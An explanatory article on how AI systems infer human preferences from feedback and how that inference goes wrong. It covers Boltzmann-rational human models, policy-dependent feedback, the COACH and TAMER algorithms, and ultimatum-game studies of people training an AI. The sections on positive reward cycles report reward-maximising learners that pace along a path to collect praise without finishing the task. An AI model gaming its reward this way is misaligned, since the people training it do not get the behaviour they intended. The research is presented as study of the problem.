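# Bias in inferring human values from feedback given during interaction

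## How preferences are inferred from a person's reactions to an agent

Many AI systems learn what people want from how people respond to them. A user might praise an answer, delete a suggestion, rewrite a sentence, or move a robot's arm by hand. Each response is some evidence about the user's preferences, and software can combine many responses into a numerical estimate of what the user values. *Interactive feedback* is any human response to an agent's actions, given during or just after them, from which a system infers preferences. People respond to the merits of an action, but also to what the agent did earlier, what they believe it can do, and what they hope it will learn. An estimate that ignores these other influences can be wrong and stay wrong however much feedback the system receives.

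A person using a program that drafts e-mail replies sometimes sends a draft unchanged and sometimes cuts two paragraphs first, deletes the draft, or stops the program halfway through. Occasionally she clicks a thumbs-up. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, this program is called an *agent*. It observes a state (the message and the earlier correspondence) and takes an action (the draft). Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for the person, such as 3 for a short reply that settles the matter and −5 for one that promises a meeting she cannot attend.

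Nobody, including the user, has written down that reward function. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points out that defining a valid reward function for many real problems is as hard as solving them. So designers have the system learn an estimate of the function, called the *reward model*, and train the agent on that estimate.

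The best-known way to infer preferences from people's reactions is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which AI companies use to train chat assistants. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer. A neural network then learns to score outputs in a way that makes the recorded preferences likely. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy to produce high-scoring outputs. The procedure assumes that there is a true reward function and that people's judgements reflect it, apart from noise. Developers can keep collecting judgements while the policy changes, in which case the agent's behaviour and the feedback influence each other.

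### Running a model of the person backwards

*Reward inference* means estimating a person's reward function from their behaviour or feedback. It needs a *human model*, an assumed rule that links the reward function to the feedback. The human model predicts what a person will do given what they value, and inference uses it to work back from what they did to the values that would have made it likely. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models how a person with given preferences would choose, adds a prior (how plausible each set of preferences is before any data), and uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's preferences from their choices.

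An inferred preference is only as reliable as the model of how a person's preferences affect their reactions. A deleted draft is strong evidence that the user disliked it under a model in which people delete what they dislike, but almost no evidence under one in which the user empties the folder every Friday.

By far the most common human model is the *Boltzmann-rational* one. It has people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. For an option c with reward r(c), out of a set of options:

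P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / (sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set)

β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they pick the best option almost every time. With two options worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

Evidence about a preference builds up over repeated choices. Suppose a user either likes short replies (short is worth 1, long is worth 0) or likes long ones (the reverse), and the learner starts out considering both equally likely. The user then picks a short reply. At β = 1, this choice is 73% likely if she likes short replies and 27% likely if she likes long ones, so the learner now assigns a 73% probability to her liking short replies. A second short pick raises this to 88%, and a third to 95%.

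Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann rule by assuming only that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The rule is the maximum-entropy distribution under that assumption, meaning the one that adds the least further information, and a wider margin means a lower β. Simple human models like this one also keep the learning problem tractable, which Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, take to be the main reason researchers use them.

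*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model, and notes that designers usually fix β at a single value meant to capture how noisy human feedback is overall. This is a rather odd model of human limitations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a person would need a perfect estimate of every action's value to be perfectly Boltzmann-rational. Even the person's mistakes depend on those exact values, because they determine how likely each action is.

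### Pushes, words and off switches as choices

The Boltzmann rule needs a set of options that the person chose from, but most reactions do not specify one. When a person shoves a robot arm aside, for example, it is unclear what they chose and what the alternatives were.

Jeon and colleagues argue that nearly all such behaviour is a *reward-rational choice*, meaning an approximately reward-maximising choice from a set of options that may be only implicit. Their method requires the set of options the person could have taken and a *grounding function*, which translates each option into something the robot might do. The translation is needed because a reward function can score only the robot's behaviour, not a person's shove or sentence. The Boltzmann rule then applies as before.

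When a person compares two behaviours, the options are the behaviours themselves and need no translation. When a person can switch the robot off, the options are to press the button or do nothing, and each has to be translated into a behaviour. Doing nothing translates into the robot finishing what it had planned. Pressing the button translates into what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still for the rest of the time. A press is therefore treated as a preference for stopping at that point over carrying on. For example, an e-mail user who presses stop is taken to prefer half a draft to the finished one. The robot can also learn from the press about plans it has not yet tried.

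For a physical correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given at that moment. Each push translates into the robot's original path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point. A learner can also interpret instructions by considering what the person could have said instead. "Do not go into the water" is literally consistent with a robot that never moves, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay put. The kind of reaction is also informative. Someone who switched the robot off could have corrected it instead, which suggests that a correction would not have fixed the plan.

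This one equation covers a lot, but its weakness is that nobody observes the implicit set of options. The designer has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. For example, the e-mail user may delete drafts because she has never found the edit button. If the designer assumes she considered editing and rejected it, the learner will infer that the drafts are too poor to fix.

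### Kinds of feedback

Lindner and El-Assady sort common types of feedback along three dimensions. Feedback is *direct* when the person gives it to the agent and *indirect* when the agent gets it by watching the person. It is *synchronous* when it comes in real time and *asynchronous* when it comes before or after the agent acts. It is *instructive* when it tells the agent what to do and *evaluative* when it only tells the agent how well it is doing.

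In this scheme, pressing the stop button is direct, synchronous and evaluative feedback. Cutting two paragraphs from a finished draft is direct, asynchronous and instructive. A frown that the laptop camera catches while the program is writing would be indirect, synchronous and evaluative. The user's old sent mail, from which a program can learn how she writes, is indirect, asynchronous and instructive.

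The larger taxonomy of Metz and colleagues has nine dimensions, and one of those it adds, whether the system asked for the feedback, matters a good deal for bias. If the system asked, the designer knows how it chose the cases people judged, but people who volunteer feedback choose the cases themselves. An optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down tends to mark a very good or very bad response, so a learner that treats those clicks as a fair sample of all responses starts from a false assumption. Silence is also hard to interpret, since it can mean that the user agreed or was busy.

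Metz and colleagues also model feedback as depending on a "feedback state" with separate parts for the person (knowledge, tiredness), the interface and the agent. Most models of humans in use omit that dependence. Lindner and El-Assady criticize these models as static because a person in them responds the same way from the first interaction to the last, although in practice the person and the agent learn about each other as they interact.

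### Noise and bias

A worked example shows what a static model can cost. Suppose a person accepts an action of the agent with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(value − standard)))

where the value is the action's reward, with 0 meaning no better or worse than doing nothing, and the standard is the level to which the person currently holds the agent.

If an action is worth 1 and the person's standard is 0, the person accepts it 73% of the time. A learner that applies the formula to these reactions, assuming a standard of 0, estimates the value at about 1. The estimate is typically off by about 0.23 after 100 reactions and about 0.02 after 10,000, because the error is random noise that shrinks with more data.

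If the agent then does good work for a month, the person comes to expect more and the standard rises to 2. The action does the person just as much good as before, but the acceptance rate is now 27%. A learner that still assumes a standard of 0 solves the same equation and gets −1, which wrongly classes a helpful action as harmful. More data narrows the margin of error around this wrong value, and after 10,000 reactions the estimate is −1, give or take 0.02. This is *inference bias*, an error in the inferred preferences that does not shrink as more feedback of the same kind comes in.

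The formula is not a contrivance. Jeon and colleagues read praise and punishment in the same way. They cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, so in their model a punishment says that the person would rather have had the behaviour they expected. Set β to 1, call the reward of the expected behaviour the standard, and their equation is the acceptance rule above. (A close relative uses the *advantage*, how much better an action is than what a given policy would achieve on average from the same state.)

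If the standard were 2 for every action, every inferred value would be too low by 2. The ranking of actions would still be correct, though the agent might decide to do nothing at all. A changing standard can make the ranking wrong too. Suppose the agent tries an action worth 0 in its first week, when the standard is 0, and tries an action worth 1 only after a month of good work, when the standard has risen to 2. The learner infers a value of 0 for the first action and −1 for the second, so it prefers the worse one. Feedback that changes with the agent's current or recent behaviour is called *policy-dependent feedback*.

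The learner cannot attribute the refusals to a noisy user. With the standard held at 0, the user accepts an action worth 1 at least half the time at every β ≥ 0, so no amount of noise produces a 27% acceptance rate. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes adjusting β instead of leaving it fixed, which amounts to weighting each observation by how faithful one expects it to be. That would let better evidence outweigh a month of refusals, but a refusal still wouldn't count in the action's favour.

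A learner that knows a standard exists still cannot work out the value from acceptances alone. Acceptances determine only the difference between value and standard, here −1, so a value of 1 with a standard of 2 fits them exactly as well as a value of 0 with a standard of 1. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine it. The value is therefore not identifiable from acceptances, and the learner needs another source of information about the standard.

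A person can also bend feedback on purpose. Conitzer and colleagues give the case of a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two other raters to give it 6. An honest 3 would make the average 5. By entering 0 the rater drags it down to 4, closer to where they think it belongs. The 0 is not a slip, and a learner that takes it for the rater's opinion of the response will be wrong every time the rater does this. (Taking the median would defeat the trick, since it stays at 6 either way.)

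*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares learners that know which irrationality a simulated person has with learners that always assume Boltzmann rationality, using randomly generated decision problems and a driving simulation. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationalities themselves did, and some irrationalities made inference easier for a learner that knew about them. For example, one simulated person is short-sighted, sees only the nearby reward on a grid, and walks to it. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the distant reward were not much larger, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward is not much larger, even though the person never saw it.

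*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two results about how errors in the assumed model of a human affect the inferred reward. The negative result is that, for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, one can construct a hypothetical human who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The construction is adversarial because it alters the human's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset.

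The good answer needs an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly says that raising the reward of something a person already prefers never makes them switch away from it. Under that assumption

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the real and the assumed human

where c is a positive constant from the assumption and the divergence (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how differently the two would act in the situations the real human meets. Simulated demonstrators with false beliefs or short horizons fitted the pattern. So did ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game of setting a spacecraft down on a pad, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved towards how these people really played, the error in the inferred reward fell.

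This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to build better human models, but less so for anyone who only collects more data, because the bound does not depend on the amount of data. Interactive feedback adds another problem. The people in these experiments were demonstrating a task, not reacting to an agent, so the difference between the real human and the assumed one stayed fixed during each inference. In the acceptance example, that difference arises because the agent improves.

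### Biased relative to what?

In the acceptance example, the action is simply stipulated to be worth 1, but nobody supplies that number for a real person. An inference can be biased only relative to what it was supposed to recover, here called the *target preference*. There are at least three candidates for the target preference, and they can differ.

The most practical standard is what the person would choose outside the interaction. An experimenter can measure this directly by showing the e-mail user the same drafts side by side, with no earlier interaction to influence her and no program to teach, and recording which she picks. But people can make mistakes in these choices too.

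The second candidate for a person's preferences is what they would choose after reflection. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still fail to identify what this person values. Their algorithm allows for temptation through *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern in which people take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one test, a simulated diner ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. That estimate is only slightly better than even, and it depends on a theory of which choices were lapses.

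The third candidate is how the person wants the agent to act towards others. The e-mail user may be curt with her colleagues and still want her assistant to be polite to them. If she rejects curt drafts for that reason, her feedback accurately reflects how she wants the assistant to write but is misleading as evidence of how she would write. Whether it counts as biased depends on which of the two the designer was trying to infer.

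Some researchers doubt that there is always a true set of preferences to infer. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward function may not exist where people judge by subjective and inconsistent preferences, as in matters of taste. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind people's behavioural quirks exist, and whether correcting for the quirks might discard information. They also worry that someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. That worry seems right, and is a good reason to state what the inference is meant to find before correcting any feedback. Unlike an experimenter who assigned the rewards, the operator of a deployed assistant usually does not know what the inference should find.

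Feedback can misrepresent what a person wants for several reasons. People grade an agent against its recent performance, behave differently because they know an AI is learning from them, or hold false beliefs about the environment or the agent. Pushing or interrupting an agent can convey only part of what the person wants, and users of a recommender may choose with future recommendations in mind. Some biases produce the same patterns in the data as a genuine preference would. A learner can also influence the feedback it learns from, which matters in practice once companies train chat and coding assistants on their users' reactions.

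## A virtual dog experiment on feedback that depends on past performance

The acceptance example assumed that people hold an agent to a higher standard as it improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether real people do this. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked each to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares.

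Other researchers had noticed that people who train an agent give less feedback as training goes on. People may reward improvement, which a well-trained agent has little room for, or they may get tired. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters needed everyone to have trained for the same length of time, with only the dog's past performance differing.

### One step, three histories

The experimenters told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest route around the green.

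Each participant then watched three episodes, in which the dog walked from the same starting square to the goal. After every step, the participant set a slider whose labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through doing nothing, to praise and treats. The software recorded the setting as a number from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. The feedback did not affect the dog, because the experimenters had fixed all its moves in advance. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly for one group of participants, alright for another and well for the rest. In the last episode, it behaved alright for everyone.

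The dog's first step in the last episode was identical in all three groups, so the ratings of that step are the ones that matter. If people judged actions purely on their merits, the groups should have rated it about equally.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
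| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the step, and everyone else tended to punish it. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue is a poor explanation for this because a tired trainer's ratings should drift towards 0 rather than change sign.

The praise was far from unanimous, though. The median was 24, so half of the bad-dog group gave about 24 or more, but the other half must have averaged below zero to bring the mean down to 9.8. A learner that assumed every trainer rewards improvement would misinterpret the feedback from quite a few of these people.

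The experiment shows that people can give the same action positive or negative feedback depending on what they believe about the agent. That belief may have come from watching the dog, from hearing the labels "bad", "alright" and "good", or both. It is also unclear whether participants compared the step with the dog's average performance, its most recent walk, or whatever they had come to expect. Each person gave only one critical rating, of a single step by an imaginary dog, and the paper does not report how many people took part. Because the dog never learned, the experiment also does not show how much this kind of feedback harms a learner that misunderstands it.

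### Advantage as a model of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback behaves roughly like the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its current policy afterwards. V(s) is what it can expect if it just follows its current policy from s. (Both totals usually discount later rewards, so that a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive.)

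Suppose an action is worth 5. While the agent's policy is worth 0, the action's advantage is +5 and the trainer praises it. Once the policy is worth 10, the advantage is −5 and the trainer scolds the agent for the same action. The trainer has been consistent throughout, but a learner that treats each rating as the action's reward, and averages equally many of each, infers a reward of 0. With nine early ratings for every late one, it infers 4, so its estimate depends on when the agent tried the action.

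The dog experiment has the same structure. Walking through the green is the worst option, the detour is better, and the short route is best. If the agent nearly always picks one option, V(s) is close to that option's value. The detour therefore has a positive advantage if the agent nearly always walks through the green, and a negative advantage if it nearly always takes the short route.

Professional animal trainers deliberately adjust their feedback to the animal's past performance. Behaviour analysts teach them to praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement and to punish it later, a strategy called *policy shaping*. They also teach *differential feedback*, or larger rewards for larger improvements, and *diminishing returns*, or less praise for a good action as it becomes a habit. Advantage has all three properties. For example, it has diminishing returns because V(s) approaches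 Q(s, a) as the agent becomes certain to choose action a, so the advantage shrinks to 0.

Advantage only partly fits the dog data. When an alright dog stays alright, its behaviour has an advantage of 0, yet participants gave it −18.3 on average. That is lower than the rating from people who had just watched a good dog get worse, although the difference between those groups could be chance. Participants knew the correct route and may have lost patience with a dog that was not getting closer to it. The regret preference model, which compares behaviour with the best possible policy instead of the current one, would explain the low score but not the praise in the bad-dog group. People may well use both standards at once.

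### How COACH learns from the feedback

If feedback is an estimate of advantage, a learner can use it without working out a reward function. MacGlashan and colleagues introduced an algorithm based on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), alongside the experiment.

An ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm has two parts. The actor is the policy, a formula whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) determine how likely each action is. The critic estimates how much better or worse each step turned out than expected, which is an estimate of the advantage, and the algorithm adjusts the actor accordingly. COACH removes the critic and puts the person's feedback in its place. One round goes like this:

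1. The agent picks an action at random, using the probabilities its policy assigns.
2. The person gives a number f, such as +1 or −1. Silence counts as 0 and changes nothing.
3. The program calculates which change in the parameters would make that action more likely. It divides this by the action's current probability, so that actions the agent takes often do not get more than their share of the adjustments.
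4. The program changes the parameters in that direction, in proportion to f. Negative feedback moves them the opposite way.

In symbols, with θ for the parameters, α for the learning rate and π(s, a) for the probability of action a in state s:

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

A simple policy might keep a preference score for each action and choose by the Boltzmann rule. If an action has a 20% chance of being chosen, the learning rate is 0.05 and the feedback is +5, the action's score rises by 0.05 × 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2. If the agent later improves elsewhere and the same action earns −5, its score falls by a similar amount. The two ratings contradict each other if they are read as measures of the action's worth, but under COACH both are correct instructions, because the agent should take the action more often while its alternatives are bad and less often once it has something better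 to do.

The "convergent" in the name refers to a guarantee that the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it, though a very different policy might be better. This rests on a theorem about policy gradients that Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999. For the guarantee to hold, the average feedback for an action must equal Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be anything that does not depend on the action, and the agent must learn from the states and actions that its own current policy produces.

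The freedom in v(s) is valuable because it lets COACH work without separating an action's value from the person's standard, which a learner that only sees acceptances cannot do. If a trainer marks down every action in some situation by 18 points, the adjustments cancel out on average, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the agent cannot make all its actions less likely at once. So the unexpected −18.3 might do no harm to COACH. That depends on whether participants would have marked down the other possible steps from that square equally, and each participant saw only one step from it.

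The trainer must get the differences between actions right. This is a demanding assumption, because Q(s, a) depends on what the agent will do next. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to give exact advantages, and in practice has to guess its policy by watching it. The guarantee does not cover a trainer who praises a step while wrongly believing that the agent will follow it up sensibly.

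### COACH against TAMER and Q-learning

TAMER, developed by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, was the main earlier method for learning from a human trainer. It treats each rating as a sample of a fixed reward for the action, learns to predict that reward, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward without considering later rewards. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also treats ratings as reward but tries to maximise their total over time.

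MacGlashan and colleagues compared the three learners on a simulated 8 by 5 grid, with a reward of 5 at the goal and a row of squares directly between start and goal that each carried a penalty of 1. Three simulated trainers gave different kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination of trainer and learner 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
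| The task's own rewards, mostly 0 | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor at first; reasonable once feedback also reached earlier actions |
| +1 for each correct action, +5 at the goal, −1 on bad squares | Failed | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Advantage over the current policy | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

The experiment supports COACH less strongly than it appears to, because each kind of feedback suits one of the learners by design. COACH was therefore almost certain to do best with advantage feedback. The more useful test is how each learner does with feedback it was not designed for. COACH also does well with that feedback, though it needs a changed setting to learn from the task's own rewards.

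The researchers also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using a game controller that gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, but people typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the program applied each rating to the action six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following a pink ball, but failed at the two that the trainer built from simpler behaviours.

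In one particularly odd TAMER failure, the trainer wanted the robot to stay still whenever it could see the ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer used many quick rewards to teach it to stay for the ball, then trained it further to advance on the cylinder. When the trainer showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after being rewarded once for this, it drove forward.

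A single reward was smaller than the total that TAMER had learned to predict for staying, so TAMER lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. Praise for staying therefore counted against staying. This cannot happen under COACH, because any positive feedback makes an action more likely.

The robot results come from one trainer, who co-wrote the paper and used the training strategies that COACH is built to exploit. They show that the method can work on a physical robot, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work with the general public. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to the video game Minecraft, where an agent has to learn from raw pixels and human feedback alone.

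### Why a dog might never enter the house

Q-learning failed in the grid when it received praise for every correct step. The same problem can arise if a dog owner gives a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. When the dog is one step from the door, it can go in for one last biscuit, which ends the walk, or it can keep stepping back for nothing and forward for another biscuit.

Suppose the dog wants to maximise biscuits, and a biscuit one step later is worth 0.9 of a biscuit now. Going in is worth 1 biscuit, while pacing back and forth for ever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, so the dog stays outside. Going in would be better only if a biscuit one step later were worth less than about 0.62 of a biscuit now.

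This is a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone call it the "positive circuits" problem and trace it to people's tendency to give more positive than negative feedback. They find that the problem appears when an agent gives substantial weight to future rewards. Their *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* calls the tendency to give more positive feedback *reward positivity* and examines in six experiments how it interacts with discounting and with whether a task has an end. Their *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) found that positive feedback also caused problems in tasks that go on indefinitely.

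TAMER avoids the loop by considering only the reward for the next action, so the dog has no reason to step back. But the trainer must then give feedback on nearly every action, because a reward at the goal cannot influence the steps that led there. For the same reason, TAMER could fail to learn from the task's own rewards.

### Praise as a message

People may reward a dog in a way that teaches it to pace because they do not think of praise as something the dog will try to collect. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) argue that people use rewards and punishments to signal whether an action is correct. They expect the learner to work out what behaviour the teacher has in mind. A learner that understood this would go into the house. A teacher who saw rewards as incentives would notice that pacing earns repeated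 rewards and prevent this, either by rewarding only arrival or by punishing steps backwards.

In their first experiment, 39 people rated single steps by a series of different dogs on a small grid with a path, a garden and a house. The participants also judged whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback, such as two scoldings followed by two praises, to nothing at all. The researchers used these judgments to identify loops where the feedback was positive overall by that participant's own view of what dogs like, and 36 of the 39 participants created at least one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with purely physical labels (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and purely verbal ones, 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 people did so, respectively.

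In another experiment, 41 people trained a virtual dog whose improvement the researchers had scripted. After the dog had done the task perfectly for seven days of game time, praise for the correct steps along the way had fallen but was still about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Feedback based on advantage would also have fallen, but to near 0.

In the most telling experiments, people trained real learning algorithms. Each of the three versions had 180 participants, and two used virtual dogs while the third used a virtual child. People taught the whole task to the algorithms that interpreted feedback as signals of correct behaviour. The algorithms that maximised reward generally learned to stay on the path and collect praise there without going in. Simulated teachers that used rewards as incentives could teach all the algorithms, so the task itself was not the obstacle.

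People also did not adapt. Over ten game days, they cut rewards no faster for learners that were exploiting them. The algorithms that were best at maximising reward were generally the hardest to teach. Ten short sessions are not much practice, so people might still be able to learn to train a reward-maximising agent, but a designer who deploys one to ordinary users should expect them to make this mistake. Experiments in *Punishment* also support the communicative reading, since people expected a punishment that carried a message but left the offender no worse off to work as well as one that left the offender worse off.

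Neither model of feedback explains all the results. In its simplest form, the communicative model has people praise correct actions and punish incorrect ones regardless of what the learner did before, so it cannot explain why one group praised the dog's detour and another punished it. Ho and colleagues suggest extending their model by letting feedback depend on how competent the teacher believes the learner to be. They point to older studies in which people took praise as a bad sign when it came from a teacher who knew their ability, presumably because it implied low expectations. Teachers do keep track of competence, since participants' ratings of the dog's ability in the experiments with scripted dogs correlated at 0.93 or higher with its actual ability.

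People also differ in what they mean by praise. In the first of these experiments, 15 of the 39 participants gave feedback that closely matched the correctness of each action. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction. This second pattern is also a problem for COACH, because equal praise for stepping forward and stepping back cancels out on average. The agent would learn to stay on the path but not which way to walk along it.

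### Teachers who are not teaching

If people communicate through their reactions, it seems natural to build learners that expect this. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examine what happens when such a learner is wrong about the person. They study demonstrations, in which the person performs the task, rather than praise. They call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her goal, and *pedagogic* if she acts to teach the robot what the goal is. A robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes.

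Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses either one equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone take the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal robot concludes that grass has a one in three chance of being allowed. A pedagogic robot concludes that grass is certainly forbidden, since a pedagogic person would have walked on it if it were allowed. If the person was just walking home, the pedagogic robot's certainty is unjustified.

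Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let U be how well the person and the robot do together, in any task where they share the same goal:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The proof has three steps. First, a pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so a literal robot cannot do better with her. Second, a pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, so the pair do at least as well as they would if she did not. Third, a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot cannot do better with her. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is pedagogic therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes she is literal.

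They then tested the four pairings on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. These people crossed a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a penalty, and the robot had to infer which colours were which. In one condition, people were asked only to earn points. In the other, they were told that another person would learn from their demonstration and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though the difference was not significant.

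Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The pedagogic model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. In simulations, a similar mixture of people lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

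The researchers gave the robot a more accurate model of people, one that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted the demonstrations far better, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. They also constructed a small example in which a model that predicts behaviour better supports worse inferences about goals. This can happen because a model can predict well by getting common actions right, while inference depends on how its predictions differ between one goal and another. Checking how well a human model predicts feedback, which is the obvious way to validate it, may therefore not show whether it supports accurate inferences.

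The theorem requires the teaching person to do at least as well with the literal robot as a person who was not trying to teach. It therefore does not show that learners should always take people literally and treat praise as reward. Ho and colleagues' participants did not meet this condition when they trained reward-maximising learners. Their signals worked worse than plain incentives would have, but they kept sending them.

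## Ultimatum game experiments with people who know they are training an AI

Praising or scolding a virtual dog costs the trainer nothing, so it is hard to tell how much trainers care about what the dog learns. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used a task in which feedback costs money. They compared people who knew that an AI would learn from their choices with people who had not been told about any training.

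The task was the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, decides how to split a sum of money with another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get the shares the proposer chose, but if the responder rejects, neither gets anything.

Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real responders often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. A person who turns down $2 out of $10 apparently prefers getting nothing to getting $2 while the proposer keeps $8. Researchers therefore use responders' choices to infer how much money people will give up over unfairness. That inference assumes that the responder is reacting only to the current offer, and is not also using her rejection to teach the proposer what to offer later.

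### Giving up money to train an AI

Treiman and her co-authors recruited 217 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies, and analysed data from 213 of them. Each participant was the responder in 24 rounds of splitting $10. The software presented the partner as an AI in 12 rounds and as another participant in the other 12. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers followed earlier studies in classing offers of $3 or less as unfair.

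The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI that they would meet in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. These participants also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The other 103, the control group, played the same game without any mention of training.

People who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01), but there was no significant difference for fair offers (p = 0.58). The effect of training depended on the fairness of the offer (F = 8.97, p = 0.003). Judging from the test statistics, the groups' acceptance rates for unfair offers differed by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect.

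The sacrifice was also small. The experimenters paid each participant 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost at most 15 cents. If every amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all the unfair offers gave up 5 cents on average. The follow-up session paid 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer 34 cents more in the paid round would have made up the loss. Participants may simply have rejected unfair offers to earn more in the follow-up session. Kool gave this explanation to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the project, and did not find the result very surprising.

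The second experiment tested that explanation by adding an AI that only other people would face. The researchers told 127 people they would face the AI they were training, told 107 that only other participants would face it, and told a control group of 101 nothing about training.

Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 for each), with gaps about twice as large as in the first experiment. The researchers found no difference between the training group that could gain from the AI's later behaviour and the one that could not (p = 0.69).

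In the second experiment, both training groups also accepted fewer of the offers that the researchers had classed as fair. Most of that difference came from $4 offers, which leave the proposer with $6. This makes sense, because someone who wants to teach an AI to split money evenly has a reason to reject $4. In the first experiment, however, participants treated $4 offers the same whether or not they were training an AI. The results of the two experiments were consistent for clearly unfair offers.

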